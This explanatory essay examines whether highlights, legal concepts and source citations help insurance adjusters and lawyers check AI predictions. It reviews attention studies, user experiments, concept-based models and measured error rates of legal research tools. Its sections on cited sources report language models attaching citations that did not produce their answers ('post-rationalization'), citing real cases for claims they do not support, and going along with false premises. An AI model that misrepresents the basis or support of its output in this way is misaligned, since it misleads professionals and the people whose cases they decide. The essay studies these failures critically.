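The best-known dispute about faithfulness is about attention weights. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if the weights explain an output, they should rank words in roughly the same order as gradients and deletion do, and very different weights should produce a different output. They tested both expectations on recurrent networks, an older type of model that processes a text word by word, using texts that included film reviews, news articles and hospital records.

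The rankings agreed only weakly. On film reviews, attention scored about 0.37 against gradients and 0.30 against deletion, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Agreement with gradients rose to about 0.65 with a simpler model that processed each word separately. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent network causes the weak agreement because it mixes information from the whole text into its representation of each word, so a high weight on one word may reflect information from another.

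They also searched for alternative weights that left the output almost unchanged. In one negative film review, the model had put heavy weight on "waste". Other weights, which emphasised "was", gave the same 0.01 probability that the review was positive. A reader who saw those highlights would conclude that the model had classified the review as negative because of the word "was". Such alternatives were easy to find for most texts. The main exception was hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few words largely determined the output and moving the weights away from them changed it.

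Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the weak correlations convincing but rejected the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had altered a finished model's weights by hand, separately for each text, so no trained model had produced the altered weights. The film reviews in the data average 179 tokens and the model outputs a single number for each, so unsurprisingly many sets of weights lead to the same output.

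Wiegreffe and Pinter's own experiments gave mixed results. Making all the weights equal hardly changed performance on news articles, where the F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) was 0.960 instead of 0.964. Attention explains little in a model that performs about as well without it. On the diabetes records, however, equal weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706. Wiegreffe and Pinter then used the learned weights in a much simpler network that processed each word in isolation. On diabetes, it scored 0.753 with those weights, 0.404 with equal ones and only 0.503 with weights from a model trained to make similar predictions while attending to different words. On anaemia records, the weights from the model trained to attend to different words did just as well as the learned ones.

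So learned attention weights often point to words that are informative for the task. This is evidence in their favour, but it doesn't show that a particular output depended on those words. Another test in the same study, more relevant to the adjuster's work, compared eight versions of the same model trained from different random starting points. On records of patients without diabetes, the weights already varied a good deal between versions. If an insurer retrains its model, the highlights on an old claim could therefore change even if the output stays the same.

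Researchers continued to use attention as an explanation after *Attention is not Explanation*. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asked why anyone who wants faithful word scores should prefer attention to methods designed for that purpose, such as gradients and LIME. The usual answer is that attention weights require no extra computation, which has little to do with faithfulness. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, expected the debate to continue for some time, and in 2025 Pawar and colleagues still defended attention as a source of partial transparency.

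In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) tested whether attention increased people's trust and reliance, using only tasks on which attention agrees with other measures of importance. They concluded that attention fails as an explanation even on these tasks.

### Due process

A misleading explanation can also be unfair to the person whose case is being decided. In *Explanation in Hybrid, Two-Stage Models of Legal Prediction*, Branting (2020) warns that post-hoc explanations such as LIME may mislead users about the basis of a decision and so raise due-process issues. Due process broadly entitles people to know the case against them and to answer it before a court or public body decides.

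He is concerned with people who represent themselves and the officials who decide their claims. He points out that models predicting legal decisions from text use statistical features such as word frequencies, which may have nothing to do with the merits of a case. A law firm planning its strategy may still want to know that a certain judge's name is associated with a certain result. But an official can't give that association as a reason for her decision, because she has an institutional duty to justify each decision, whatever software she consulted.

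The driver's claim might go to a public tribunal, where a model recommends rejecting it because of the phone call, but the program highlights the text about the radio. The driver would then spend his hearing explaining that he looked down for only a second. He could argue this well and still lose because nobody had told him about the phone call. The official could write a reasonable decision about inattention without noticing that the model had based its recommendation on the phone call.

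Branting states the due-process point in one sentence, without developing it. He also cites an opposing view from work by Stranieri and colleagues on Australian family law, which used an opaque model to calculate divisions of marital property and attached post-hoc explanations to them. One defence of this practice is that legally sound reasons justify a decision however the software reached its figure. That is reasonable if the official tests the reasons and would decide differently if they failed. If she adopts them because they sound right, the tribunal has given the driver reasons that did not produce the result. Branting adds that highlighting text by attention had proved ineffective for decision support, referring to his own experiment with 61 people.

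### How a reader builds a justification

Sceptics have a psychological explanation for why officials and adjusters would adopt such reasons. A reader who sees an answer and a marked passage tries to work out how the passage could lead to the answer, and she can usually find a way. This feels like checking the answer, although she has only looked for support. Nothing prompts her to look for a sentence that points the other way.

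Rahimi and Jain (2022), in *Testing the effectiveness of saliency-based explainability in NLP using randomized survey-based experiments*, checked whether readers do this. They took ten product and restaurant reviews that a language model had classified as positive or negative. In five reviews, they highlighted the five words with the highest gradient scores. In the other five, they highlighted random words, excluding the top five. They asked 56 people whether the highlighted words in each review strongly suggested the model's answer. Participants earned a point for accepting a real highlight or rejecting a random one.

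Participants scored an average of 6.43 out of 10, where guessing would give 5. They accepted 4.02 of the five real highlights (about 80%) but rejected only 2.41 of the five random ones. They could tell the difference to some extent, but they still accepted random selections of words as reasons about 52% of the time.

Rahimi and Jain suspect that participants saw the answer and then invented a link to the highlighted words. The experiment is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. Some participants may simply have agreed that the review was negative, which was clear without the highlights, and random words in a short review will sometimes be relevant by chance. The survey does show that people accept bad highlights, but because the researchers assumed that all ten of the model's answers were correct, it can't show whether highlights lead people to accept wrong answers.

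Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, did include wrong model predictions. They asked 26 people, mostly with experience of machine learning, to think aloud while using a model. Half judged whether a person earned more than $50,000, and half guessed a person's profession from an online biography. Each participant decided 16 cases alone, then decided them again with the model's prediction, which was wrong in six. For eight cases, participants also saw a LIME explanation, which took the form of coloured highlights in the biographies. For the other eight, they saw the two most similar cases from the training data, with the model's prediction and the correct answer for each.

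Participants overrode the model for three reasons. Some had a strong view of the answer before considering the prediction. Some thought part of the explanation was wrong, such as too much weight on a person's age. Others saw a sign that the model was unreliable, for instance that it had misjudged both of the similar cases.

Highlights seem to have interfered with the first of these. One participant complained that the highlights made them "think less", even when the marked words were uninformative. Another described scanning the coloured words instead of reading the biography. A participant who saw the prediction "professor" next to highlighted medical terms built a justification for it, deciding that the person could be a professor of medicine, and accepted the answer.

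The counts of correct decisions for the biographies, added up from the paper's results, show the effect on errors.

| Explanation | Model right: alone | Model right: assisted | Model wrong: alone | Model wrong: assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted words | 47 of 65 | 58 of 65 | 17 of 39 | 9 of 39 |
| Two similar biographies | 41 of 65 | 55 of 65 | 20 of 39 | 19 of 39 |

When the model was wrong, participants with highlights made the right decision in 23% of cases, although they had got 44% of the same cases right alone. With similar biographies, the share they got right hardly changed, at 49% against 51% alone. Both kinds of assistance helped when the model was right, so overall accuracy rose from 60.0% unaided to 64.4% with highlights and 71.2% with similar biographies.

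These numbers are small, and Chen and colleagues call their statistics exploratory. The study also had no condition in which people saw the prediction without an explanation, so the wrong prediction itself may have caused some or all of the damage in the first row. The similar biographies may then have helped people resist that prediction.

The comments don't fully fit the sceptics' account either. In ten cases, participants changed a correct profession to the model's wrong one after seeing highlights. They agreed with the explanation in only three of these. In three others they had no firm view, and in four they thought the highlighted words were poor evidence but followed the model anyway. People can over-rely on a model by building a justification for its answer, but they may simply defer to it at least as often. Across both tasks, highlights also helped participants correct three answers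 that they and the model had both got wrong, each time because they disagreed with the weight the explanation gave to some feature.

Chen and colleagues mention a different account, from Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against the ease of deferring to the model. This would explain why each view seems so persuasive for the kind of task it draws on. A responsive 50-word passage takes seconds to check and is enough to show that the document is responsive. To check a highlight in a liability claim properly, an adjuster has to read the rest of the file, which is the work they hoped to avoid.

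### The facts in dispute

Researchers can find out whether highlights are faithful only by testing the model in use. Disputes, debugging and Branting's due-process concern all depend on the result, but an attorney who confirms that a highlighted passage is responsive can ignore it.

Whether lawyers accept the highlighted passages as reasons is a separate question, and supporters and sceptics could draw opposite conclusions from the same approval rate. If lawyers approved 90% of the highlights, a supporter would say that the model had found the right evidence, while a sceptic would ask how many of those highlights accompanied wrong answers.

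To test whether highlights expose errors, researchers need to give professionals both right and wrong outputs, with highlights for some readers and not others, and compare how many of the wrong outputs each group corrects.

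## Explaining a prediction in legal concepts

Some researchers think a professional needs to know which legally relevant fact the model found in the highlighted text, whereas supporters and sceptics of highlights both assume that the text itself is the explanation. An adjuster who sees "insured liable" beside the marked radio sentence has to guess how that sentence affected the prediction. If the program also gives a reason, such as "insured driver distracted", she has a specific claim to check. If it attaches "insured driver failed to give way" to the sentence about the grey car, she knows at once that the model has confused the two drivers.

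Branting argues that showing people the steps of a computation is useful only if the steps use concepts that have a legal meaning or describe the facts of a case. The connection weights inside a neural network do neither. He therefore proposes using one model to find the relevant concepts in the text and a second model to predict the decision from those concepts.

A concept-based model first identifies concepts from a fixed list that people have defined, then predicts the outcome from them. If the second stage receives only those concepts, the predicted outcome must depend on them, which removes part of the faithfulness problem. But the first stage may still identify the wrong concepts, or identify the right ones for a bad reason.

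### Eight concepts for accident statements

In *Regulation of Language Models With Interpretability Will Likely Result In A Performance Trade-Off*, Kenny and Shah (2024) used 150,000 accident statements to build a concept-based model for insurance claims. They wanted to find out how much performance a language model would lose if it were forced to use human-defined features in a way people could inspect. Their model has eight concepts, including "insured vehicle liable".

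The model turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that places sentences with similar meanings close together. Each concept has a prototype, which is a point in the same space that stands for a typical expression of the concept. The program takes the squared distance d² between a sentence and a prototype and converts it into a similarity score:

similarity = log[ (d² + 1) / (d² + ε) ]

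Here log is the natural logarithm and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The similarity is log(1.1 / 0.1) ≈ 2.40 at a squared distance of 0.1, and log(1.5 / 0.5) ≈ 1.10 at 0.5. A sentence far from the prototype has a similarity close to zero, but never negative.

For each possible output, the model multiplies the similarities by weights and adds up the results to get a score. Training determines the size of each weight, but an expert fixes its sign. Since similarities are never negative, the sign determines whether a concept can raise or lower that output's score. The concept "insured vehicle liable" can therefore never count as evidence that the insured driver was not liable, whatever odd patterns the old claims contain.

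A simplified version of the model has only two concepts and uses the closest sentence for each. "Insured vehicle liable" has a weight of +1, and "other vehicle liable", a concept invented for this example, has a weight of −1. The radio sentence is 0.1 from the first prototype, which gives a similarity of 2.40, and the grey-car sentence is 0.5 from the second, which gives 1.10. The score for "insured liable" is 2.40 − 1.10 = 1.30, so the model predicts that the insured driver is liable. If the grey-car sentence were 0.05 from its prototype instead, its similarity would be log 21, or about 3.04, so the score would fall to about −0.64 and the prediction would flip.

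The program can show the adjuster both sentences and both numbers. She may well think that a car coming out of a side road without lights deserves more than half the weight of a glance at the radio. She can judge this much better than she could from a single yellow mark, because she also sees the counter-evidence.

How much she learns depends on the concepts, though. A concept that names a fact would be more useful than "Insured vehicle liable", which is nearly the same as the answer. She can see from that label that the model took the radio sentence as a sign of liability, which she could have guessed, but not whether the ground was inattention, speed or a failure to give way.

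The fixed signs also don't control which sentences the model places near a prototype. The model could place the sentence about the phone call close to "insured vehicle liable", and it would then rely on the call without breaking the expert's rule.

### The cost in accuracy

The constraints made the model less accurate. On liability, accuracy fell from 68.68% to 60.75%, or about eight more wrong outputs per 100 claims. Kenny and Shah's headline figure for the drop in classification performance is 7.34%.

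This loss could be worth accepting if the concepts helped adjusters catch enough more errors. Suppose an adjuster follows 90% of correct outputs and corrects 30% of wrong ones. With the unconstrained model, team accuracy is 0.6868 × 0.90 + 0.3132 × 0.30 = 71.2%. To reach the same accuracy with the concept-based model, she would have to correct 42% of the wrong outputs, which is a large but not absurd improvement to expect from an explanation.

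Some of the accuracy may be lost because the model can no longer use details that shouldn't count, such as the phone call, to match the old claims. The rest of the loss presumably comes from relevant details that don't fit any of the eight concepts. The two accuracy figures don't separate these causes, so an insurer can't use them to work out how much useful information it would give up.

Another difficulty is that the labellers agreed with each other only 61.2% of the time. This figure isn't comparable to the model's accuracy, which is similar but measures how often the model matched a set of labels. Low agreement between labellers makes it hard to know how accurate any model could become on such material. It also means that an adjuster and a model can disagree about a statement without either being clearly wrong.

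### The pilot with eight adjusters

Kenny and Shah then tested the system with eight working adjusters, making theirs one of the few studies of highlights with the people who would use them. Each adjuster judged eight statements. For half of them, the adjuster also saw the model's prediction and a highlighted sentence. Adjusters averaged 110 seconds with this help and 123 seconds without it. They made one error in 64 judgments.

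Kenny and Shah conclude that such systems improve speed and "appropriate confidence" compared with no AI assistance. The 13-second (about 11%) saving is plausible but uncertain, because it rests on 32 assisted and 32 unassisted judgments by people whose reading speeds may differ a lot. The claim about confidence is much weaker, and the pilot can't show that adjusters became better at judging when the model was reliable.

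The main reason is that there were almost no errors to catch. If adjusters already decide nearly every statement correctly, help can make them faster or more confident, but hardly more accurate. Greater confidence is appropriate when nearly all answers are right, but the pilot shows very little about claims where the model misleads people.

The adjusters also saw the prediction and the highlight together. The prediction alone might have saved the same 13 seconds or more, since they would have had less to read.

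Finally, the statistically significant test compared adjusters who had sped up with assistance with those who had not, rather than comparing assisted with unassisted judgments. If an adjuster's four assisted statements happened to be short and simple, she would work through them quickly and probably feel sure of her answers, even while ignoring the model. She would then be placed in the group that sped up, making that group look more confident for reasons unrelated to the help. Deciding in advance who gets help on which statements protects against this problem, but grouping people afterward by a result of the experiment loses that protection.

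No larger trial of this model seems to have followed, and some newer insurance research has taken a different approach. In *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on warranty claims, drawn from a history of millions, to read a description of a problem and recommend a corrective action. The aim is again to speed up adjusters' decisions. They assessed the recommendations through human evaluation and automated measures of similarity in meaning. An adjuster who receives a recommendation still needs some way to tell when it is wrong.

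### SCALE: finding the facts behind a legal finding

Branting, Pfeifer and colleagues found no demonstrable benefit from attention highlights and then developed a concept-based system called SCALE, which they describe in *Scalable and explainable legal prediction* (2021). Their cases are disputes over internet domain names, which World Intellectual Property Organization panels decide. To have a domain name transferred, a trademark owner must show that the name is identical or confusingly similar to the trademark, that the holder has no right to the domain name, and that the holder registered and used it in bad faith.

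These requirements are legal concepts, and a layperson may not know what would satisfy them. SCALE therefore adds a layer of factual features beneath them. One feature that supports "confusingly similar" is that the domain name contains the whole trademark. Anyone can check this in a few seconds, so a wrongly detected feature should be fairly easy to spot.

The system works in four steps:

1. Annotators mark clauses and sentences in a few published decisions. They record what type of statement each one is, such as a factual or a legal finding, which legal requirement it concerns, and which factor it expresses.
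2. A program copies these labels to sentences with similar embeddings in the remaining decisions.
3. A separate model for each of 46 factual features learns to detect that feature in the text of a case.
4. Another model predicts the outcome from the detected features.

The second step reduces the manual labeling the method requires. In early work on the system, two annotators without legal training labeled 25 decisions, and the program extended their labels to a collection of about 16,000. On a test set of six decisions, the annotators' chance-corrected agreement was 80% on the legal requirement and 68% on the factor.

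Copying labels by similarity is risky in law because a sentence that finds bad faith and one that finds no bad faith may differ by one word and so have nearly the same embedding. The team tried to compensate by recording whether each label was positive or negative, but preliminary results were still much better for predicting complainants' wins than their losses. Complainants won 91% of the cases. When the program predicted that a complainant would lose, it was right only 30% of the time, though it found 73% of the actual losses. It also worked from the panels' written findings, which should be easier than predicting from an undecided claim.

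SCALE can point out what is missing from a claim, whereas a highlight can only mark text that is there. In Branting's example, a claim fails on the first requirement, and the system could show the claimant that she hasn't asserted that the domain name contains her trademark, or that it consists of her trademark plus a disparaging term. An adjuster would similarly benefit from a note that nothing in the file establishes who had the right of way.

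The idea that explaining a prediction in legal concepts helps people is still a hypothesis, and Branting and colleagues use that word for the usefulness of their factors. Branting also complains that research on legal decision support has badly neglected studies of what people representing themselves need.

### Legal factors in human rights cases

Researchers at the University of Liverpool started from the legal reasoning and added machine learning later. With expert help, they built a model of Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to a fair trial. The model works like a checklist with several levels. The state has respected the right only if the case meets the requirements on all five issues: general fairness, a public hearing, a reasonable time, the presumption of innocence and the minimum rights of the defence. The checklist has 18 intermediate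 factors under these issues and 34 more specific ones under those.

Simple logic connects the levels. For example, "no unreasonable delays" holds if the applicant was responsible for the delays or if the delays were justified. If neither is true, the reasonable-time issue fails and the model outputs a violation. The chain of failed conditions explains the prediction in terms that a human rights lawyer would use.

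*Explainable AI Tools for Legal Reasoning about Cases* (Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2023) turned the model into practical tools and evaluated how effective and usable they were. *Annotating Legal Cases from the European Court of Human Rights* (Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon) reports that this approach is right in more than 90% of cases, while machine learning on the same court's cases rarely gets above 80%. So using legal concepts doesn't always reduce accuracy. But in the hand-built version, a person has to read the case and decide which factors are present, which is a large part of a lawyer's work.

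The early tool's questions also required considerable knowledge of the convention. Atkinson, Collenette and Bench-Capon worked with an expert to break them down into more suitable ones. A few lawyers then used the prototype and gave very positive feedback. This suggests that they would accept explanations of this kind, but it doesn't show whether they would notice a wrong one.

Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023), in *Combining a Legal Knowledge Model with Machine Learning for Reasoning with Legal Cases*, trained language models to find the factors in the text so that people don't have to read for them, using a separate model for each of the 57 issues and factors. These models can also use attention weights to link a factor to passages in the case. This again produces highlights, now with legal labels, but whether attention reflects the model's reasons is still disputed.

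The Liverpool researchers ran two user studies. In one, 27 final-year law students labelled cases with the factors to produce training data. In the other, 41 final-year students of law or computer science read the facts of cases and predicted whether the court had found a violation. Nineteen of the 41 had received training in the legal model.

The trained students agreed with each other on 70.9% of predictions, compared with 68.6% for the others. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.258 and 0.236, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. If knowing the right concepts made legal judgment much easier, the trained students should have agreed far more often. Mumford and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups, and suspect that the students needed worked examples from an expert.

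The students saw no predictions or explanations from software, so this did not test decision support. But it does suggest that a list of legal concepts is not much use to people who haven't practised applying it. Working lawyers might do better, and adjusters usually know their own company's liability rules well.

### The work of labelling and the risk of wrong concepts

The labelling study gives an idea of how much work it takes to produce training data. After an evening of training, the 27 students labelled 695 cases in eight hours each, or 216 hours in total. They were faster than the researchers had expected, partly because they read only the section on the court's legal reasoning. In a trial run, labelling the 34 most specific factors had demanded too much concentration, so the students labelled only the issues and intermediate factors. The researchers derived the remaining labels by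 rule.

The students agreed on about 90% of the labels, but most factors play no part in most cases, so much of this was agreement that a factor was absent. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.574. Mumford and colleagues consider this strong for a task with 23 items per case, but they acknowledge that they had no expert reference set to compare the labels with. An insurer would need similar labelling for each line of business, and again whenever its liability rules changed.

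Even with these labels, the models had trouble finding the factors. The next table shows average results, with F1 out of 100.

| Level | Number of items | F1 for finding an item | Accuracy | Accuracy if a program always gives the commoner answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issues | 5 | 55.0 | 81.0% | 78.9% |
| Intermediate factors | 18 | 36.6 | 88.2% | 89.0% |
| Specific factors | 34 | 38.2 | 88.2% | 90.0% |

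The F1 scores are more informative than the accuracy figures, which look respectable even though a program that marked every specific factor "absent" would be more accurate while finding nothing. An F1 score of 38 could mean, for example, that the model finds 38% of the cases in which a factor matters and that 38% of its detections are correct. This is still well above random guessing, which scores about 15 on the specific factors. Scores varied widely around the averages, from 0 to 75 among the specific factors, and were generally lowest for rare factors.

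Part of the difficulty is that the models read only the facts of the case, while the students had labelled the court's reasoning. Mumford and colleagues chose this deliberately, since a tool for predicting outcomes won't have the court's reasoning. They also made the task easier by merging "this factor is satisfied" with "this factor is relevant but not satisfied". The models in this experiment therefore detect that a case raises the question of delay, but not whether the delay was acceptable. In the accident claim, this would be like telling the adjuster that right of way matters, but not who had it.

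Errors in detection then pass into the prediction. If a model judged each of the five issues correctly 95% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all five right in only 77% of cases. Mumford and colleagues describe a 2009 system in which Ashley and Brüninghaus combined a logical model with automatic detection of factors. The logical model was more than 90% accurate when people identified the factors, but less than 70% accurate when the software did. Language models have improved enormously since then, so the loss may be smaller today, but this is still the right comparison to ask a vendor for.

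An adjuster may also find a wrong concept harder to reject than a plain highlight. Suppose the program marks the sentence about the grey car and labels it "insured struck a stationary vehicle". The driver did say that he ran into the car's door, and hitting a stationary vehicle is a familiar ground for liability. With an unlabelled highlight, the adjuster would have to think of that justification herself. The label supplies it, and she will reject it only if she rereads the sentence and notices that the grey car was coming out of a side road.

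## Source passages cited by language models

Some people think a professional doesn't need to know how a model reached its output if she can check it against a source. Attorneys already do this in document review, when one highlighted passage is enough to show that a document is responsive. Newer legal and claims tools apply the idea to answers and summaries written by a language model, which the software links to pages in a file or a legal database.

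Suppose the adjuster's tool summarises the claims file and writes, "The insured looked down at his radio and ran into a grey car (page 3)." She opens page 3, the driver's statement, and finds both facts. She also reads that the grey car came out of a side road without its lights on, which the summary omitted. She found the omission without learning anything about the model, but only because she opened the page, and nothing in the summary suggested that she needed to.

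### Causing an output and supporting it

A passage causes an output if the model would have written something else without it, and supports an output if a reader can infer the output from it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls sources that support an output "corroborative" and training data that influenced it "contributive". Support doesn't depend on the model, so page 3 would support the sentence about the radio equally well if a different model had written it.

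Suppose the tool writes that a driver coming out of a side road has to give way, and cites page 12 of the insurer's liability rules, which states that rule. The model may have learned the rule in training and would have written the same sentence without page 12. In that case, page 12 supports the sentence but didn't cause it. Conversely, a page about private driveways could lead the model to write a sentence about side roads that the page doesn't support.

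Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the document both supports the statement and influenced it. They call it "post-rationalization" when a model answers from its training and then attaches a document that agrees. They argue that this leads to misplaced trust, especially in fields such as law, where the documents are complex and it is hard to check whether they support an answer.

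When a model cites page 12 of an insurer's document for a liability rule, an adjuster who finds the rule there has little reason to care whether the model relied on the page or on its training. The difference matters if the insurer later amends the page so that the two drivers share liability. A model that relied on the page should then change its answer, but one that relied on its training may repeat the old rule and still cite page 12. By then, the adjuster may have stopped opening citations because so many had been correct.

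### How a tool attaches passages to text

Most of these tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. The details vary, but the process usually looks like this:

1. The program cuts the file into short passages. Wallat and colleagues used passages of 100 tokens.
2. It ranks the passages by how well they match the question. One common method, BM25, looks for shared words and gives rare words more weight. Others compare embeddings.
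3. It gives the best few passages to the model. In the set-up of Wallat and colleagues, BM25 selected 30 passages and a second ranking model reduced these to five.
4. The model writes the answer. It may add citations as it writes, or a program may search for a matching passage for each statement afterwards.

**Retrieval before writing** determines which passages the model can cite. Suppose the adjuster asks, "Did the insured admit that he was distracted?" The driver's statement will rank high. A police report on page 17, in which a witness describes the unlit grey car, may not rank in the top five because it contains nothing about distraction. The answer can then be accurate and correctly cited but omit the strongest evidence against liability, and checking the citation won't reveal the omission.

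**Citation while writing** lets the model cite the passages it used, but doesn't guarantee that it will. Wallat and colleagues tested this with Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to give answers with citations. They took short statements from its answers to general questions, typically two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", pasted them onto the end of other documents, and asked the questions again. They treated any citation of these altered documents as a sign of post-rationalization, because containing a stray phrase shouldn't make a document count as a source.

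The model cited randomly chosen documents with a pasted phrase in only 12% of cases. The share rose to 57% for documents that the model had judged relevant but had not cited, and to 55% for documents that it had cited for something else. The researchers had altered all these documents to attract citations, so the figures don't measure how often ordinary citations are post-rationalized. The test also depends on the extra text not changing how the model produced its answer, which Wallat and colleagues acknowledge they didn't verify. Still, the results show that a shared phrase can be enough to attract a citation, which is a concern in a claims file where "grey car" might appear on 20 pages.

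**Matching after writing** can't show what caused the answer, because the program looks for a passage only after the model has written the answer. The program can still find passages that support the answer well, depending on how it measures a match.

LUMI, a system that Wehnert, Padmanabhan and De Luca (2024), in *LUMI*, built to explain search results, shows how this kind of matching works. They demonstrated it on the Japanese Civil Code. The user chooses a query and one of the articles the search has found, selects part of the query, and sets the length of the passage to look for. LUMI then highlights the part of the article that best matches the selected words and displays a similarity score. It computes similarity from embeddings u and v, scaled to length one:

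similarity = u · v

For the search itself, it rescales the scores s to run from 0 to 1:

rescaled score = (s − lowest s) / (highest s − lowest s)

The user can see which part of an article corresponds to which part of her question, and Wehnert and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why a search missed a relevant article. But a similar passage doesn't necessarily support an answer, and a match can overlook a "not", as SCALE's copied labels can. The rescaling can also mislead, at least if the program rescales the scores separately for each query. If the only three articles score 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20, the first is rescaled to 1, even though it may be a poor match. The paper doesn't report a test with lawyers.

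### Real sources with wrong claims attached

A link to a genuine source can make a false statement look well supported. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit examined two briefs that a lawyer had drafted with CoCounsel, an AI tool from Westlaw. His client was challenging a sentence increase for leading others in drug trafficking. The briefs attributed three quotations to real authorities that did not contain them. The lawyer also wrote that the court had reversed a similar increase in an earlier case, *Washington*, when it had upheld one.

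A working link to *Washington* could have prevented this error only if someone had read the case. The lawyer had spent six hours adding to the first draft, and he admitted that he hadn't adequately checked it. The court held that citing real authorities did not excuse him, because lawyers must verify their citations whatever tools they use.

A citation can be wrong even when the wording of the claim matches the cited passage. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), an article in an online legal journal, recounts a 2024 example in which Lexis+ AI described a rule from the case *Arturo D.* as good law and cited the decision that had overruled it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that whether an authority supports a claim depends on factors such as the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the proceedings. A reader can't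 check these factors by comparing the claim with the linked paragraph.

*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) points out that checking whether a citation supports an answer can take substantial independent legal analysis. A lawyer who wants to confirm that a case is still good law and applies to her client may have to do much of the research herself. This weakens the case for citations as explanations, since their main attraction is ease of checking.

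### How often the citations fail

The best-known figures for commercial tools are from 2024. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put more than 200 legal questions to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or cited a source for a proposition the source didn't support. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on more than one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about one in three. The share of answers with unsupported citations can't be higher than these figures and is probably lower, because the figures also include errors of law.

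LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In a reply to the study published by Legal Dive, the company said its own data suggested a much lower rate, and that "linked" means a user can open the reference through a hyperlink. *Washington* would meet that definition, so the promise is much weaker than it sounds. Thomson Reuters said in a statement on infoDOCKET that the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI for a purpose it wasn't intended for. This is a fair objection to the figure for that product, but it doesn't explain the higher rate for Westlaw's research tool. According to a blog quoted by LLRX, the vendors relied on internal data they had not made public.

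Both companies have since released newer products, so the 2024 rates are out of date, but independent testing has lagged behind these releases. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared three legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT and with lawyers working without generative AI. It used 200 questions, with responses collected in July 2025. The legal products averaged 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT, but scored six points higher than ChatGPT for the quality of their sources. All four products scored higher overall than the lawyers.

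These are good results, but a score for source quality doesn't show how many citations failed to support the text. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders were missing. Vendors had to agree to take part and could withdraw before publication, and Vals AI has a customer relationship with at least one participant. Every participant struggled with the one question that required a 50-state survey. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis advertise such surveys as a way to save days or weeks of work.

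Two studies from 2026 give error rates for other kinds of system. The table sets them beside the older figures.

| Study | Systems | What counts as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magesh and colleagues | Three commercial tools, tested in 2024 | Wrong information, or a source that doesn't support the claim | 17–33% of answers |
| Das and colleagues | Eight research systems | At least one claim that the evidence doesn't support | 8–48% of answers |
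| Liu and colleagues | Eight generations of ChatGPT models | A case that doesn't exist, or whose name and reference don't match | 1–25% of citations |

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested two search methods with four language models on questions about the EU's data protection regulation and Luxembourg's civil code. Their best system used BM25 and GPT-5. On the data protection questions, only 1.5% of its claims lacked support, but 20.1% of its answers contained at least one such claim. The second figure is higher because the answers averaged 18 claims each. Half of the faulty answers contained just one unsupported claim. A lawyer who spot-checks three of 18 claims will find a single unsupported one only one time in six.

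Das and colleagues also found that many systems accepted a false assumption in the question. For example, the regulation doesn't require companies to submit assessments to a public registry, but when asked how it requires this, the systems often answered as if it did. Similarly, an adjuster who asks where the driver admitted liability could get a link to the radio sentence, though the driver admitted only to looking down.

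The exact rates are uncertain. The same GPT-5 system produced unsupported claims in 8.3% of its answers to the original civil code questions. On 142 further questions written by a legal expert, the rate was 33.8% for the civil code and 22.5% for data protection. Some reported figures are also inconsistent. For one system, 4.2% of answers reportedly contained an unsupported or contradicted claim, but 18.3% contained a contradicted one. By the paper's definitions, the second figure can't be larger than the first.

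Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, had ChatGPT models draft legal documents from 92 prompts and checked the roughly 8,000 case citations they produced. The share of fabricated citations fell from about 25% with early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% with a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, so newer models don't necessarily fabricate fewer citations. The count excludes real cases that don't support the text, such as those in *Farris*. The study also tested general-purpose models rather than legal research products.

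None of this gives a current error rate for the leading commercial tools. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes the available studies as tests of particular tools on particular tasks at one point in time, in a field that changes faster than researchers can test it. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) still relies on the 17–33% range. It also mentions a federal case from October 2026 in which someone admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. That case and *Farris* show that unchecked output from current tools still reaches courts, but they don't show how often the tools are wrong.

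Software can do some of the checking. Liu and colleagues inserted errors into excerpts from real appeal briefs, added statements of case holdings written by language models, and had models look for the errors. GPT-5 with search tools found 84.4% of them, including 83.2% of the misrepresented cases but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers. It also raised many false alarms. *From Process to Evidence* notes that the checker that found the most errors flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones. A lawyer would still have to look up each flagged citation, and might get used to dismissing the flags.

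### Showing what a summary leaves out

A link to the source passage can help the reader check what a summary contains, but not find what it omits. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) presents a prototype that looks for both errors in a summary's content and omissions. A deposition is a witness's sworn testimony before trial. The nine transcripts used in the paper average about 3,760 lines.

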